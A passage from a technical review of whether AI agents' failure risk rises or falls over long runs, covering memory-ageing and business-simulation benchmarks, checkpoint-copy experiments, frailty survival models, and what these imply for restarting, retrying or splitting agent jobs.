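- *Maintenance* errors follow an operation on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that writes its memory.

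The table shows results for five of the ten memory systems, all using the model gpt-6-luna. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50, interference is the fall in accuracy on facts still stored, and revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an outdated value. The last column shows the additional share of facts lost when the researchers replaced the memory's model at session 30.

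| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full history for relevant passages) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Consolidating (rewrites its own summary) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Self-managed notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| SimpleMem | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

How much runs deteriorate depends heavily on the memory system and the model. Self-managed notes lost no more than 4% by any of the four measures with claude-haiku-5.5, but lost 76% of facts to compression alone with the older gpt-4o-mini. A pool of runs with different memory systems would therefore contain large, lasting differences between runs as well as changes within them.

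Operators may not notice this kind of ageing. Agents using naive RAG rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Agents were also less accurate when the question was part of a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym, and when they were wrong they rarely asked the user for the missing information. AgingBench tests whether an agent remembers what it was told, so it can detect forgetting but not growing skill. Because its sessions are fixed in advance, it can't show one bad decision leading to another.

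In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work on replayed real-world events for weeks. One agent produced a daily digest normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. In another task, agents predicting which Reddit posts would become popular sometimes kept a poor strategy they had chosen at the start. The first case looks like deterioration and the second like frailty that arose early. But one late breakdown does not show that the hazard rose, because a run with a constant hazard can also fail after a good week.

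An agent can also seem to deteriorate because its work gets harder. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) has agents keep computer services running while the number of faults increases. One system's success at locating faults fell from 0.29 to 0.20 during the run, while others held steady or improved. The paper compares each system with itself, but the extra faults later in the run could explain the fall. The improvements are more interesting because they happened under a heavier load. Still, no system fixed more than 6% of the faults at any point.

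### Evidence for improvement

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve while running a business. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ran the business three times each. All 15 runs finished with more money than they started with, so early and late results come from the same runs.

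Daily growth in assets was lower on days 136 to 165 than on days 16 to 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. If growth were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, independently of the others, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But all 15 runs took place in the same simulated world, so one bad season could have lowered growth in all of them. Shi and colleagues point out that weather, holidays and stock levels differ between the periods, and they don't claim that the agents got worse. Slower growth also doesn't imply a higher failure rate, because an agent with plenty of cash can grow more slowly while becoming less likely to go bankrupt.

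The agents improved in some respects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit in the later period, but higher warehouse and restocking costs cancelled most of the gain. Other agents repeated mistakes as part of a routine. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including some with no recorded sales in that period. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash requested more units of a product than the warehouse held. It corrected the request after the simulator rejected it, but made the same impossible request on day 168.

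A better test of learning gives the agent the same later task with and without earlier experience. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with mystery stories that an agent must solve by asking up to 20 questions. It compared agents that had already worked through six other stories and seen their solutions with agents that had no experience. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 12.57 points higher out of 100 with experience (95% interval 7.42 to 20.00). The other four models changed by between −3.84 and +5.93 points, and all their intervals included zero.

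The experience included official solutions, which an agent in a shop never receives. Another part of AhaBench suggests that this matters. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of new problems of the same kind after an example with an explanation and working code, but 6% after an example with only the answer. A shop's sales figures resemble the answer-only example, because they show what happened but not why.

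AhaBench also includes a simulated vending machine business that runs for a year, and it compares earnings in the first 90 days with those in the last 90. The result depends on how it counts runs that end early. Suppose four runs earn $4 a day until they close in the summer, and a fifth earns $10 a day all year. Average daily earnings start at $5.20. If the late average includes only the surviving run, it rises to $10. If closed runs count as earning nothing, as in AhaBench, it falls to $2. Either way, the average changes only because runs closed, since no run's earnings changed while it was open. This is a serious issue for Hy3 Preview, which completed only one of its five runs in the version of the simulation with refunds, phishing and machine faults.

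Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro recovered late in the simpler version. It finished the year with an average profit of $495, although its profit averaged over the whole year was −$10. At each decision, the agent saw only the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent steps, so notes from months earlier could have affected its decisions only through its stock, prices or cash. The recovery could be due to better stock, a cash cushion or luck.

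Benchmarks that unlock later tasks only for successful agents have the opposite problem. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), each of 120 professional tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks and cleared 47.7% of all levels. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it attempted would complete 24% of tasks and clear 46% of levels, so the totals are little evidence of learning. A higher pass rate at level five than at level one would not prove learning either, because the agent reaches level five only on tasks that suit it.

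Two other benchmarks try to separate learning from ability. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares agents that carry lessons from one game to the next with a control that discards everything after each game. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent gains from experience beyond what the model could already do. In its tests, agents often failed to reuse what they had learned, and simply keeping the history in view worked better than special memory systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion of how to test such agents, explains that controls are necessary because an agent can answer questions about its history without having become better at anything.

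The largest apparent improvement comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), in which agents carry out chains of dependent requests to software services. The benchmark tests each step alone and multiplies the success rates to predict how often whole chains will succeed. For two-step chains, the prediction matched the actual success rate of about 84%. For 20-step chains, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but agents succeeded 74.4% of the time. Between these lengths, each extra step added a failure risk of about 0.7%, compared with a predicted 4%.

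The benchmark paper suggests that agents may really handle long chains better than single steps, or that lenient grading may explain the gap, because the score for a chain doesn't include every intermediate check. Frailty could also explain it, since the prediction accounts for differences between models and simulated worlds but not between runs. If some runs are sound throughout and others make errors at many steps, whole chains will succeed more often than the product of the average success rates implies. The comparison also uses separate tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't follow any run as it gets longer.

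None of these studies shows the hazard falling within a run because an agent learned. Qwen 3.6 Plus's gain on the puzzles comes closest, since it was measured on the same later test with and without earlier experience, but it is a gain in score over a short series of puzzles with published solutions. The evidence for deterioration is stronger, especially the false alarms in Serval's ledger and the forgetting in AgingBench, although much of it comes from small models or tests of memory alone. Zhao also did not detect falling hazards in repeated runs of METR's tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the growth of errors over long operation as an open question.

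Few of these studies could have detected learning, so the lack of evidence for it is only a weak sign that it doesn't happen. Simulations like AutoVend already record data that could provide evidence of learning. For example, researchers could count how often the simulator rejects a restocking request for lack of stock in each month of every run. Extra cash wouldn't directly prevent these errors, and if every run finished, selection couldn't explain a falling rate. Showing that learning caused the fall would still take an experiment that changes what an agent remembers and keeps the rest of its situation the same.

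## Designing an experiment that separates selection from change within a run

A developer can save a simulation and continue it many times from the same point. Forty copies of a run can produce up to forty failures instead of one, so the developer can measure the within-run hazard, which can't be measured from ordinary failure records. Other designs need no copying, including one for runs that can recover from a failure and continue.

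### Copying runs from a checkpoint

This experiment tests whether runs that look alike on paper already carry different risks at a given date.

1. Start at least ten runs of one agent in the same simulated world, and save a checkpoint of each on day 10, when the agents have placed their first orders and written their first notes. These are the parent runs.
2. Treat the checkpoint as day 0 and start 40 copies of each parent from it.
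3. Draw new random events for the copies, but use the same 40 sets of events for every parent, so that no parent gets an easier future than another.
4. Follow each copy for 20 simulated days and count the failures for each parent.

Suppose the parents come from the invented pool, in which half the runs are fragile and fail at 0.05 a day and the other half are robust and fail at 0.002. Within 20 days, about 63% of a fragile parent's copies will fail, or roughly 25 out of 40, compared with about 4% of a robust parent's, or roughly 2 out of 40. If all runs are instead alike and each becomes safer along the same pooled curve, about 34% of the copies will fail whichever parent they come from, or 13 to 14 out of 40. Chance will usually move that count by about three either way, so 40 copies are normally enough to classify a single parent. Ten parents will almost certainly include both kinds, since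 the chance that all ten are of one kind is 1 in 512.

Differences between parents show that selection can happen, but not how much of the fall in the pooled hazard it explains. To measure that, the developer lets the parents continue and, on day 60, makes 40 new copies of each parent still running. The table gives the share of copies that fail within 20 days.

| What causes the pooled hazard to fall | Day-0 copies of all parents | Day-0 copies of the parents that reach day 60 | Day-60 copies of the same parents |
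|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 34% | 7% | 7% |
| Change within runs only | 34% | 34% | 7% |

Pooled records would give a developer only the 34% and the final 7%, which are the same in both rows. The middle column distinguishes the explanations because it gives the early risk of the runs that turned out to last, which Vaupel and Missov's split requires and failure records lack. If that risk were 20%, about half the fall would be due to selection and half to change within runs. If the day-60 copies failed more often than the day-0 copies of the same parents, those runs would be deteriorating, even if the pooled hazard was falling.

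The result depends on when the checkpoint was saved. In the earlier example, where each run signs a contract with a good or a bad supplier on day 3, copies made on day 2 would fail at about the same rate for every parent, while copies made on day 4 would fail at 63% or 4%, depending on the parent's supplier. Saving a checkpoint every day or two during the first weeks takes few resources and lets the developer find when the parents began to differ.

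The experiment needs a moderate amount of computation because copies are short. Fragile copies stop early, so a copy lasts about 16 days on average, and 400 copies take about 6,450 simulated days, the equivalent of 18 year-long runs. CEO Arena provides a rough estimate of token use. Language models ran 376 companies in its 53 simulations, and Yan and colleagues counted 8.25 billion tokens. That is about 22 million tokens per company over 500 days, or 44,000 a day, though the real figure is somewhat higher because the count leaves out decisions with incomplete records. At that rate, the 400 copies would use about 280 million tokens. Copying one company in CEO Arena would use up to eight times as many, because its seven competitors have to continue as well.

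Detecting smaller differences between runs takes more parents. If half the runs fail at a rate of 0.034 a day and half at 0.018, 49% of copies fail in the first group and 30% in the second. An experiment with 20 parents and 40 copies of each would detect that difference about nine times in ten. Adding copies of the same few parents helps less than adding parents, because the developer also needs to know how common each kind of parent is.

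The checkpoint must be complete, because a copy missing an order in transit, or recent messages the agent was relying on, starts with a problem its parent did not have. Restarting from a checkpoint may itself cause failures, so a developer should also stop and resume some parents without changing anything else, and compare them with parents that ran straight through. If all copies of one parent run on the same afternoon, a fault at the model provider may make that parent look fragile. Mixing copies of different parents in every batch avoids this.

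The failure also has to show up within 20 days. E-Commerce Bench ends a run only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so half of a 20-day window could pass before a copy that was already short of money counted as bankrupt. The day sales stop, or the first missed payment, would be a better event to measure.

Developers may be able to make checkpoints for old runs. All 53 of Yan and colleagues' simulations passed a check in which the simulator replayed them without calling the language models. A simulator that can do this can rebuild its world as it was on any past day. The developer still needs the agents' notes from that day, so it is worth keeping every version of them.

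### Counting several failures in each run

Some failures don't end a run. An agent may run out of a popular product, miss a payment or order something that doesn't exist, and then carry on. A run with many such failures resembles an aircraft in Proschan's study.

The experiment covers one kind of recoverable failure, follows every run for the same period, and records the date of each failure. Under selection, some runs have short gaps between failures throughout and others have long gaps throughout. If runs learn, the gaps lengthen within each run.

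In the invented pool, if every failure were recoverable, a fragile run would have about 18 failures in a year, at a steady pace, and a robust run would usually have one or none. The average would stay at 0.026 failures per run per day all year, because no run would leave the pool. If all runs were alike and became safer along the old pooled curve, each would average about 1.4 failures in the year, 0.9 of them in the first hundred days.

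A simple test uses only the failure dates. If a run's hazard is constant, its failures are equally likely to fall on any day, so the average failure date in a 365-day simulation should be about day 182. Frailty affects only how many failures a run has, so the test needs no assumption about how frailty varies. If each run's hazard fell steadily to half its starting value over the year, the average date would be about day 162. Detecting that shift four times out of five takes about 210 failures, which about 22 runs from the invented pool would provide.

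This design takes little extra work because the failures are often already in the logs, but developers can misread them in several ways. Errors tend to come in bursts, and the test treats each error as separate evidence, so a developer should count a burst as a single failure. If all runs share one world and start on the same date, a hard December looks like deterioration in every run. Starting runs in different months separates the effect of a run's age from the effect of the season. Recoverable failures may also have different causes from fatal ones, so fewer missed payments do not guarantee fewer bankruptcies.

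Gaps also show how the hazard changes with the time since the last failure, for instance whether an agent is more likely to fail in the week after each failure. A gap is what duration models call a spell, a period that ends in an event. Honoré (1993) proved in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* that several spells remove the need for the assumptions about the distribution of frailty that single spells require, which makes gaps much more informative than single failure times.

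The reason is that frailty cancels out. Let H(t) be the risk that a run of average frailty accumulates in the first t days after a failure, and let h(t) be its hazard on day t. A run's frailty Z multiplies both, so the probability that its first gap exceeds t₁ and its second exceeds t₂ is

S(t₁, t₂) = average of e^(−Z(H(t₁) + H(t₂))).

The rate at which this probability falls with t₁, divided by the rate at which it falls with t₂, is h(t₁)/h(t₂). The factor involving Z is the same in both rates, so it cancels.

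This can be turned into a comparison of two counts. The first is the number of runs whose first gap ended on day 5 and whose second gap lasted more than 30 days. The second is the number of runs whose first gap lasted more than 5 days and whose second gap ended on day 30. If every run has a constant hazard, the two counts are equal on average, even if the hazard differs greatly between runs. If the hazard on day 5 after a failure is three times the hazard on day 30, the first count is on average three times the second.

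Pass^2 (the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed) uses only part of this information. As Zhao notes, two runs of the same task always have the same length, so we can learn from them only how often both last equally long. Pairs of gaps cover every combination of lengths.

The result holds only if all gaps of a run share the same frailty and the length of one gap does not itself affect the hazard in the next. An agent that builds up cash during a long quiet period and is safer afterwards breaks the second condition. Honoré extends the older results of Elbers and Ridder and of Heckman and Singer to such cases, but the extension, unlike the result without this dependence, needs assumptions about the distribution of frailty. Learning over the whole run is a separate trend. The test of failure dates detects it, but in a comparison of two gaps it may look like the effect of time since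 the last failure.

### The bias from stopping at a fixed time

Most simulations end on a set day, and this affects every gap except the first. Suppose the invented pool runs for 120 days and its runs recover from each failure. Nearly all the fragile runs will have failed at least once by then, but only 21% of the robust ones will have. Fragile runs therefore make up 82% of the runs that begin a second gap. The pooled hazard is 0.026 a day at the start of the first gap and 0.042 a day at the start of the second. This increase makes it look as if the first failure damaged the agents, although no run has changed.

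The time available to observe the second gap also depends on frailty. A fragile run that fails on day 8 leaves 112 days to observe it, but a robust run that fails on day 100 leaves only 20. This violates the Kaplan–Meier method's requirement of uninformative censoring. Leaving out the unfinished last gap adds to the bias, because long gaps are the most likely to be unfinished. A gap that begins on day 100 can be complete only if it lasts less than 20 days, so gaps would seem to shorten as runs get older.

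Scheike's *Gap Time Modeling* describes the same problem in medical data, where this kind of censoring affects every waiting time after the first. It causes no trouble if the waiting times are independent and share one distribution. It can cause trouble if they differ by patient, but standard methods still work for frailty models. A frailty model includes all of a run's gaps together, finished and unfinished, and estimates the frailty they share.

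Stopping each run after ten failures instead of after 120 days would avoid the bias, but a robust run in the invented pool would take about 5,000 days to reach its tenth failure. The test of failure dates requires a fixed stopping time, so stopping at 120 days does not bias it.

### Exchanging notes, worlds and money

If copies of a run become less likely to fail with age, something the run carries is protecting it, perhaps the agent's notes, the business it has built up or its cash. To find out which, the developer can take runs that survived to day 100 and combine their parts with parts from new runs.

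The table uses the invented rates to show the expected share of failures over 20 days for each combination, assuming only one part explains the survivors' robustness. A fresh agent has no notes or earlier messages, and a new shop is at the start of its simulation.

| Combination | Robustness is in the notes | Robustness is in the business | Robustness is in the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor continues unchanged | 4% | 4% | 4% |
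| Fresh agent takes over the survivor's shop and cash | 34% | 4% | 4% |
| Agent with the survivor's notes opens a new shop | 4% | 34% | 34% |
| Fresh agent opens a new shop with the survivor's cash | 34% | 34% | 4% |
| Fresh agent opens a new shop | 34% | 34% | 34% |

In practice the results will fall between these extremes. About 30 runs per row, or 150 for the table, are enough to distinguish a 34% failure rate from a 4% one four times out of five. If a part explains only some of the robustness and lowers the failure rate from 34% to 20%, each row needs about 160 runs. The notes should come from at least ten different survivors, because thirty runs with one survivor's notes can only show whether those particular notes are good.

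The table shows where the robustness is, but not what produced it. A useful note may be something the agent learned over a hundred days, or a lucky guess from the first week that kept the run from failing. The developer can test this by giving new agents the survivors' notes as they stood on day 10 and on day 100. If selection explains the robustness, the survivors' day-10 notes should protect a new run as well as their day-100 notes do, and better than the day-10 notes of runs that later failed. If learning explains it, the day-100 notes should protect a new run better than the day-10 notes.

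The same check works for the business. If a fresh agent does well starting from day 0 in a survivor's world, that world was easy from the start, which is frailty between worlds. If it does well only when it takes over the shop on day 100, the survivor had built an advantage, such as a good range of products or reliable supplies. That advantage could have come from one lucky order, so it is worth also comparing early and late versions of the shop. A low failure rate in the row with only the cash would be the cash-cushion effect.

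A survivor's notes may recommend a supplier that doesn't exist in the new world or list stock the new shop doesn't have, so a worse result there wouldn't show whether the notes were useful where they were written. The new world should therefore keep the same suppliers, products and rules and change only the random events. Similarly, a fresh agent that takes over a shop needs a list of the shop's outstanding orders and debts, or its first mistakes will reflect a poor handover.

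CEO Arena's design makes this kind of exchange easier. Agents set their policies every seven simulated days, and at the start of each window the software clears the conversation and loads a memory file and a factual briefing. The agent itself therefore carries forward only the memory file, which a developer could copy from one company to another.

Yan and colleagues replace a language model with their fixed rules, which changes the whole agent, not just its memory. They make the swap on day 0, so it compares two agents from the start and can't show what an agent gains during a run. It does show that replacing one company's agent can affect its rivals. The company earned about $132,000 more on average with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the rules, but its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less. In a shared market, a survivor with its notes removed may do better or worse partly because its competitors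 respond.

Their results also show how much repetition is needed to detect small effects. They measured the effect of each of the eight models on each of its rivals, with five observations for each of the 56 pairs. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation between observations for only four pairs.

Other agent studies have swapped single parts, such as the model used for memory in AgingBench and the earlier experience in AhaBench. Neither followed runs until they failed, so their results concern accuracy and scores rather than hazards.

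### Nested versions of a task and planted errors

METR's data never include the same task at several lengths, so Zhao proposes testing agents on nested versions of one task. For example, a developer could take a two-hour programming job and define half-hour and one-hour versions that end at earlier points in the same work. Each version has its own success check, and the agent attempts each many times. This design makes the prefix assumption true.

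If the hazard is constant within a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. The table shows the expected success rates for three values of the Weibull shape parameter k, given an agent that passes the half-hour version of the task 80% of the time.

| Version | Hazard falls (k = 0.6) | Hazard constant (k = 1) | Hazard rises (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
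| 60 minutes | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| 120 minutes | 60% | 41% | 3% |

If METR's curves flatten only because some tasks are easier than others, the success rate on each task should follow the middle column from that task's own starting value. Success rates above the middle column would show that the hazard pooled over runs of the same task falls. Selection can still cause that, since some attempts at the same task may be less prone to failure than others. To find out whether the runs that passed the half-hour point had become safer, the developer would have to copy them. Success rates below the middle column are easier to interpret, because selection can't produce them.

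For a single task, distinguishing the first two columns four times out of five takes about 190 attempts at each of the half-hour and two-hour versions. With only the half-hour and one-hour versions, it would take almost 900 of each, so it is much more efficient to use lengths that are far apart. Writing the versions may take more work than running them, since each stopping point needs a fair check. The hazard would seem to rise if the check on the short version were lenient, or if the agent worked differently because it knew the job was short. One remedy is to give every agent the full two-hour task and test its work at the earlier points without telling it, although an agent may later repair work that failed the half-hour check.

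Planting errors can show whether errors cluster because one causes the next or because some runs are bad throughout. A developer can copy runs that have made no errors so far and put a realistic error, such as a wrong file name in the agent's notes, into a random half of the copies. If the clusters come only from bad runs, the next step should be wrong about as often in both halves. If errors cause errors, it should be wrong much more often in the copies with the planted error. About 20 copies in each half would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Rahman and colleagues' data, where the error rate was 40% after a wrong step and 3% after a correct one. The number of steps the affected copies take to return to the error rate of the others shows how well the agent recovers.

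The planted errors should be copied from the same agent's own mistakes, because a model may detect or ignore an error that it would never have made itself. Planting them at the same step in every run can't show whether late errors do more harm than early ones, so it is better to use at least two different steps.

Planted errors are the best-established of these methods in agent research, since both Sinha and colleagues and Serval used them. Hou and colleagues' study comes close to the nested design, but it used a separate set of problems at each length.

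### Frailty models for copies and existing logs

Analyzing the counts from the checkpoint experiment requires a method that treats the copies of one parent as a group, because 400 copies of ten parents contain much less information about how parents differ than one copy of each of 400 parents would. *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (Bonetti, Ratti and Hofvind, 2026) develops a suitable model for yes-or-no results and applies it to breast cancer screening in the Oslo region, where the same woman receives several invitations and attends or doesn't each time.

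Applied to copies, the model gives each parent a frailty γ, drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/θ. Each of its copies then survives with probability e^(−γu), where u is the risk over the 20 days for a parent of average frailty. The probability that a randomly chosen copy survives is

(θ/(θ + u))^θ,

and the probability that two copies of the same parent both survive is the same expression with 2u in place of u. A developer can estimate θ and u from the two observed shares. In the invented pool, 66.4% of copies survive, and so do both copies in 52.9% of pairs from the same parent. If all parents were alike, only 44.1% of pairs would survive.

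Fitting the gamma model to these two shares gives a frailty variance of about 1.9, although the true value in the two-group pool is 0.85. The estimate is too high because frailty in that pool takes only two values instead of following a gamma distribution. The model correctly shows that parents differ greatly, but the estimated variance depends on the assumed distribution. With 40 copies per parent, the developer can also plot each parent's share of failures and see the two groups directly.

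For existing logs with several failures per run, the usual frailty model is

hazard of run i at age t = z_i × h₀(t) × effect of known conditions,

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which may change with age in any way, and z_i is the frailty of the run. Known conditions include the world seed, the model version and the workload. A falling h₀(t) is evidence of change within runs, and a large variance of z_i is evidence of lasting differences between them.

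With gamma frailty of variance v, the estimated frailty of a run is

(1/v + failures observed)/(1/v + failures expected for an average run).

Suppose an average run would have three failures by now and v is 1. A run with nine failures then gets an estimate of 10/4 = 2.5, and a run with none gets 1/4 = 0.25. If v were only 0.1, the run with nine failures would get 19/13, or about 1.5, because the runs would be so similar that most of its extra failures would probably be due to chance.

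The model is much less reliable when each run has only one failure, as in most agent data. Baker and Melino (1999) tested this with simulated data in *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*. When they let either the hazard over time or the frailty distribution take any shape, and knew that the other had no effect, the estimates were good even in modest samples. When they left both free, the estimates had a large, systematic bias. Collecting more runs of the same kind may therefore not fix this, and a developer who wants flexible estimates of both would do better to look for repeated failures or make copies.

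A test for a constant hazard doesn't solve this problem either. *Test for exponentiality against Weibull and gamma decreasing hazard rate alternatives* (Meintanis, 2007) presents a test that detects Weibull lifetimes with a shape below 1. But constant hazards with positive stable frailty produce exactly such lifetimes, as in the earlier example of the steady agent, so rejecting a single constant hazard leaves both selection and change within a run as possible explanations.

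## Using the answer to predict, restart and compare agents

An operator can make some decisions without such an experiment, because they depend only on the pooled survival curve. Other decisions depend on why the hazard falls.

### Keeping a run that has lasted

In the two-group example, fewer than 1% of the runs alive on day 100 are fragile. A run alive on day 100 lasts about 496 more days on average, compared with 260 for a new run, so keeping the old run is right. Neither figure would change if all runs were alike and became safer along the same pooled curve, because the expected remaining lifetime is just the area under the survival curve after day 100 divided by the curve's height on that day.

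These figures assume the rates hold for years, which a 120-day simulation can't show. A forecast for the next 20 days is safer. About 4% of the day-100 runs fail in that time, compared with 34% of new runs. The comparison also assumes the replacement would be a new run of the same agent. If a better model has come out, the old agent's curve does not show how long the new model's runs will last.

Another reason for an agent to continue a task is that it has already done part of the work. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded coding runs to calculate what would have happened if a monitor had stopped some of them after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded run of the same task, with both runs sharing a fixed token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of its tasks if left alone. If the monitor replaced the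 half of its runs with the lowest predicted chance of success, the agent solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 set-ups, and seven of the other eight were ties.

This advantage doesn't require a falling hazard, because a replacement has to repeat the exploration that the stopped run had finished, with only 55,000 tokens left. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found something similar for two small models solving maths problems. Continuing beat restarting in all nine comparisons with matched budgets, but mostly because the partial solution saved computation. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a partial solution that seemed to contain something fresh computation could not supply.

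Continuing works less well once a run has gone wrong. In *AgentRewind* (2026), agents received feedback from a validation check and either continued, restarted with a record of their experience, or returned to an earlier state. Continuing stopped helping soonest. Returning to an earlier state worked best, by a modest margin on short tasks and a much larger one on longer ones. These agents were repairing flawed work, so the survival curve of runs that haven't failed doesn't apply to them.

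### Practice and screening before deployment

Suppose a supervisor catches every fatal mistake during an agent's first hundred days, so that no run ends. If runs learn, and learn as much under supervision as without it, they all have the low day-100 hazard when supervision stops, and about 6% fail in the next thirty days. If the pooled hazard falls only because fragile runs fail early and drop out, supervision keeps those runs in the pool. Half the runs are then still fragile at day 100, and 42% of all runs fail in the next thirty days. The records of unsupervised runs are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the supervision is worthwhile.

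Practice also screens the runs if failed runs drop out. In the two-group example, 58% of runs are still going after 30 days of such practice. Of these, 34% fail in the next hundred days, compared with 59% of runs that start without screening. The screening takes about 38 simulated days of practice per survivor, counting the runs that failed.

These figures hold under either explanation, but only if the operator deploys the same run that survived, under the same conditions. If deployment starts with an empty memory or moves the agent to a different market, the agent may lose what made it robust. Screening helps only if the deployed saved state preserves that robustness.

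Detecting fragile runs before they fail would save resources, but many predictors mainly detect hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one in 90% of pairs, counting ties as half. It does no better than chance when comparing two runs of the same task.

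One estimate is that early stopping becomes worthwhile when a monitor correctly ranks runs of the same task about 84% to 93% of the time. Early monitors do so 50% to 55% of the time. With a fixed token budget, deciding how many tokens to give each task worked better than aborting runs.

Srinivasan and colleagues found the same weakness in simple counts of an agent's actions and in a small language model trained as a monitor, both of which were no better than chance after 20,000 tokens. In the main data set, the counts reached 54% accuracy after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going.

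With the 75,000-token budget, stopping runs by predicted risk still beat stopping them at random by up to 1.98 percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues split this gain into a part from choosing which tasks to stop and a part from choosing the weaker attempts within a task. The second part was between −0.11 and +0.24 points, so nearly all the gain came from identifying hard tasks. They tested four combinations of open models and scaffolds, and a stronger monitor might do better.

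Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested a monitor that waits at least 20 steps before stopping a run. To catch more failures, they let it stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch with a fresh budget raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The share rose to 71.8% when the new run could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits, so most of the gain came from reusing the earlier work.

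Restarting an agent without a good signal can lower its chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 percentage points. Restarting where an AI judge placed the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. The newest judges would have restarted eight out of ten successful runs.

### Retrying a failed task

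A retry helps only as much as the new attempt differs from the old one. The table covers the fifty-minute tasks again, on which the settling agent and the steady agent each succeed half the time. Only the steady agent's tasks differ in difficulty.

| Attempt | Settling agent: chance of success after earlier failures | Steady agent: chance of success after earlier failures | Settling agent: tasks solved so far | Steady agent: tasks solved so far |
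|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 80% |

The steady agent does worse with each retry because the tasks it has failed are mostly hard. If frailty instead varied by run and every task were equally hard, each attempt would draw a new frailty, and the first and third columns of percentages would apply. Retrying therefore works well when failures come from fragile runs but poorly when they come from hard tasks.

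*The Retry Tax* (2026) calculates how this affects costs. In its example, an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. After one failure, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Allowing up to four attempts raises the share of completed tasks from 50% to 67%, but the average number of attempts per completed task rises from 2 to 3.4. Each additional completion takes about 7.4 more attempts. An operator should compare the cost of those 7.4 attempts with the value of a completed task, because the 3.4 average includes the tasks that succeeded early.

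Agents with similar scores on one attempt can gain different amounts from retries. On the 250 security tasks of *CWE-bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within three percentage points of each other on a single attempt. Over four attempts at each task, Astra's results varied on 44 tasks and Opus's on 66. Astra solved 72.8% of tasks at least once, and Opus solved 79.2%.

Giving a failed task to a different agent may help more than another retry, because a task's chance of failure depends partly on the agent. Astra failed all four attempts on 68 of these tasks, and Opus solved 33 of those 68 at least once.

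Retries can look much more useful on other collections. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) repeats each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of them at least once but only 18% every time, so its results varied on about three quarters of the tasks. In the coding data of Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.71 to 0.82, so a retry would change little. Reaching 94% by retrying also requires a check that recognises failures, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

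### Splitting a long job among fresh agents

A forum post from early 2026 on the economics of AI agents concludes from a falling hazard that splitting a long job among fresh agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial hazard. Its example uses a Weibull success curve with a shape of 0.7, in the range Hamilton estimated, and a future agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. By this curve, the agent would complete a 160-hour job 16% of the time. If the job is split into ten 16-hour parts for ten fresh agents, each part succeeds 69% of the time, and all ten succeed 0.694¹⁰, or 2.6%, of the time.

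The 16% is an extrapolation of the pooled curve and doesn't depend on why the hazard falls. But the claim about fresh agents requires the hazard to fall within a job, so that an agent that has survived the early hours is safer than a new one. Hamilton's fits do not show this, because jobs of unequal difficulty would produce the same curve.

The table shows what splitting the job would do under three explanations of that curve, assuming that all ten parts share the job's difficulty and that nothing goes wrong in the handover.

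| Hazard within the job | One agent | Ten fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (all jobs equally hard, k = 0.7) | 16% | 2.6% |
| Constant (jobs differ in difficulty, k = 1) | 16% | 16% |
| Rises (jobs differ more in difficulty, k = 2) | 16% | 44% |

If the hazard is constant, a fresh agent is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that is already running, so splitting a task between agents neither helps nor hurts. If the hazard rises over time, fresh agents have an advantage. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs detected no falling hazard and found tentative evidence of a rising one, though there are some doubts about the data.

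Multiplying the ten success rates also assumes that the parts are as unrelated as ten tasks picked at random. If they were, and the hazard within each part were constant, a single agent doing all ten would also succeed only 2.6% of the time. The gap between 16% and 2.6% would then come from comparing two different kinds of job, not from splitting.

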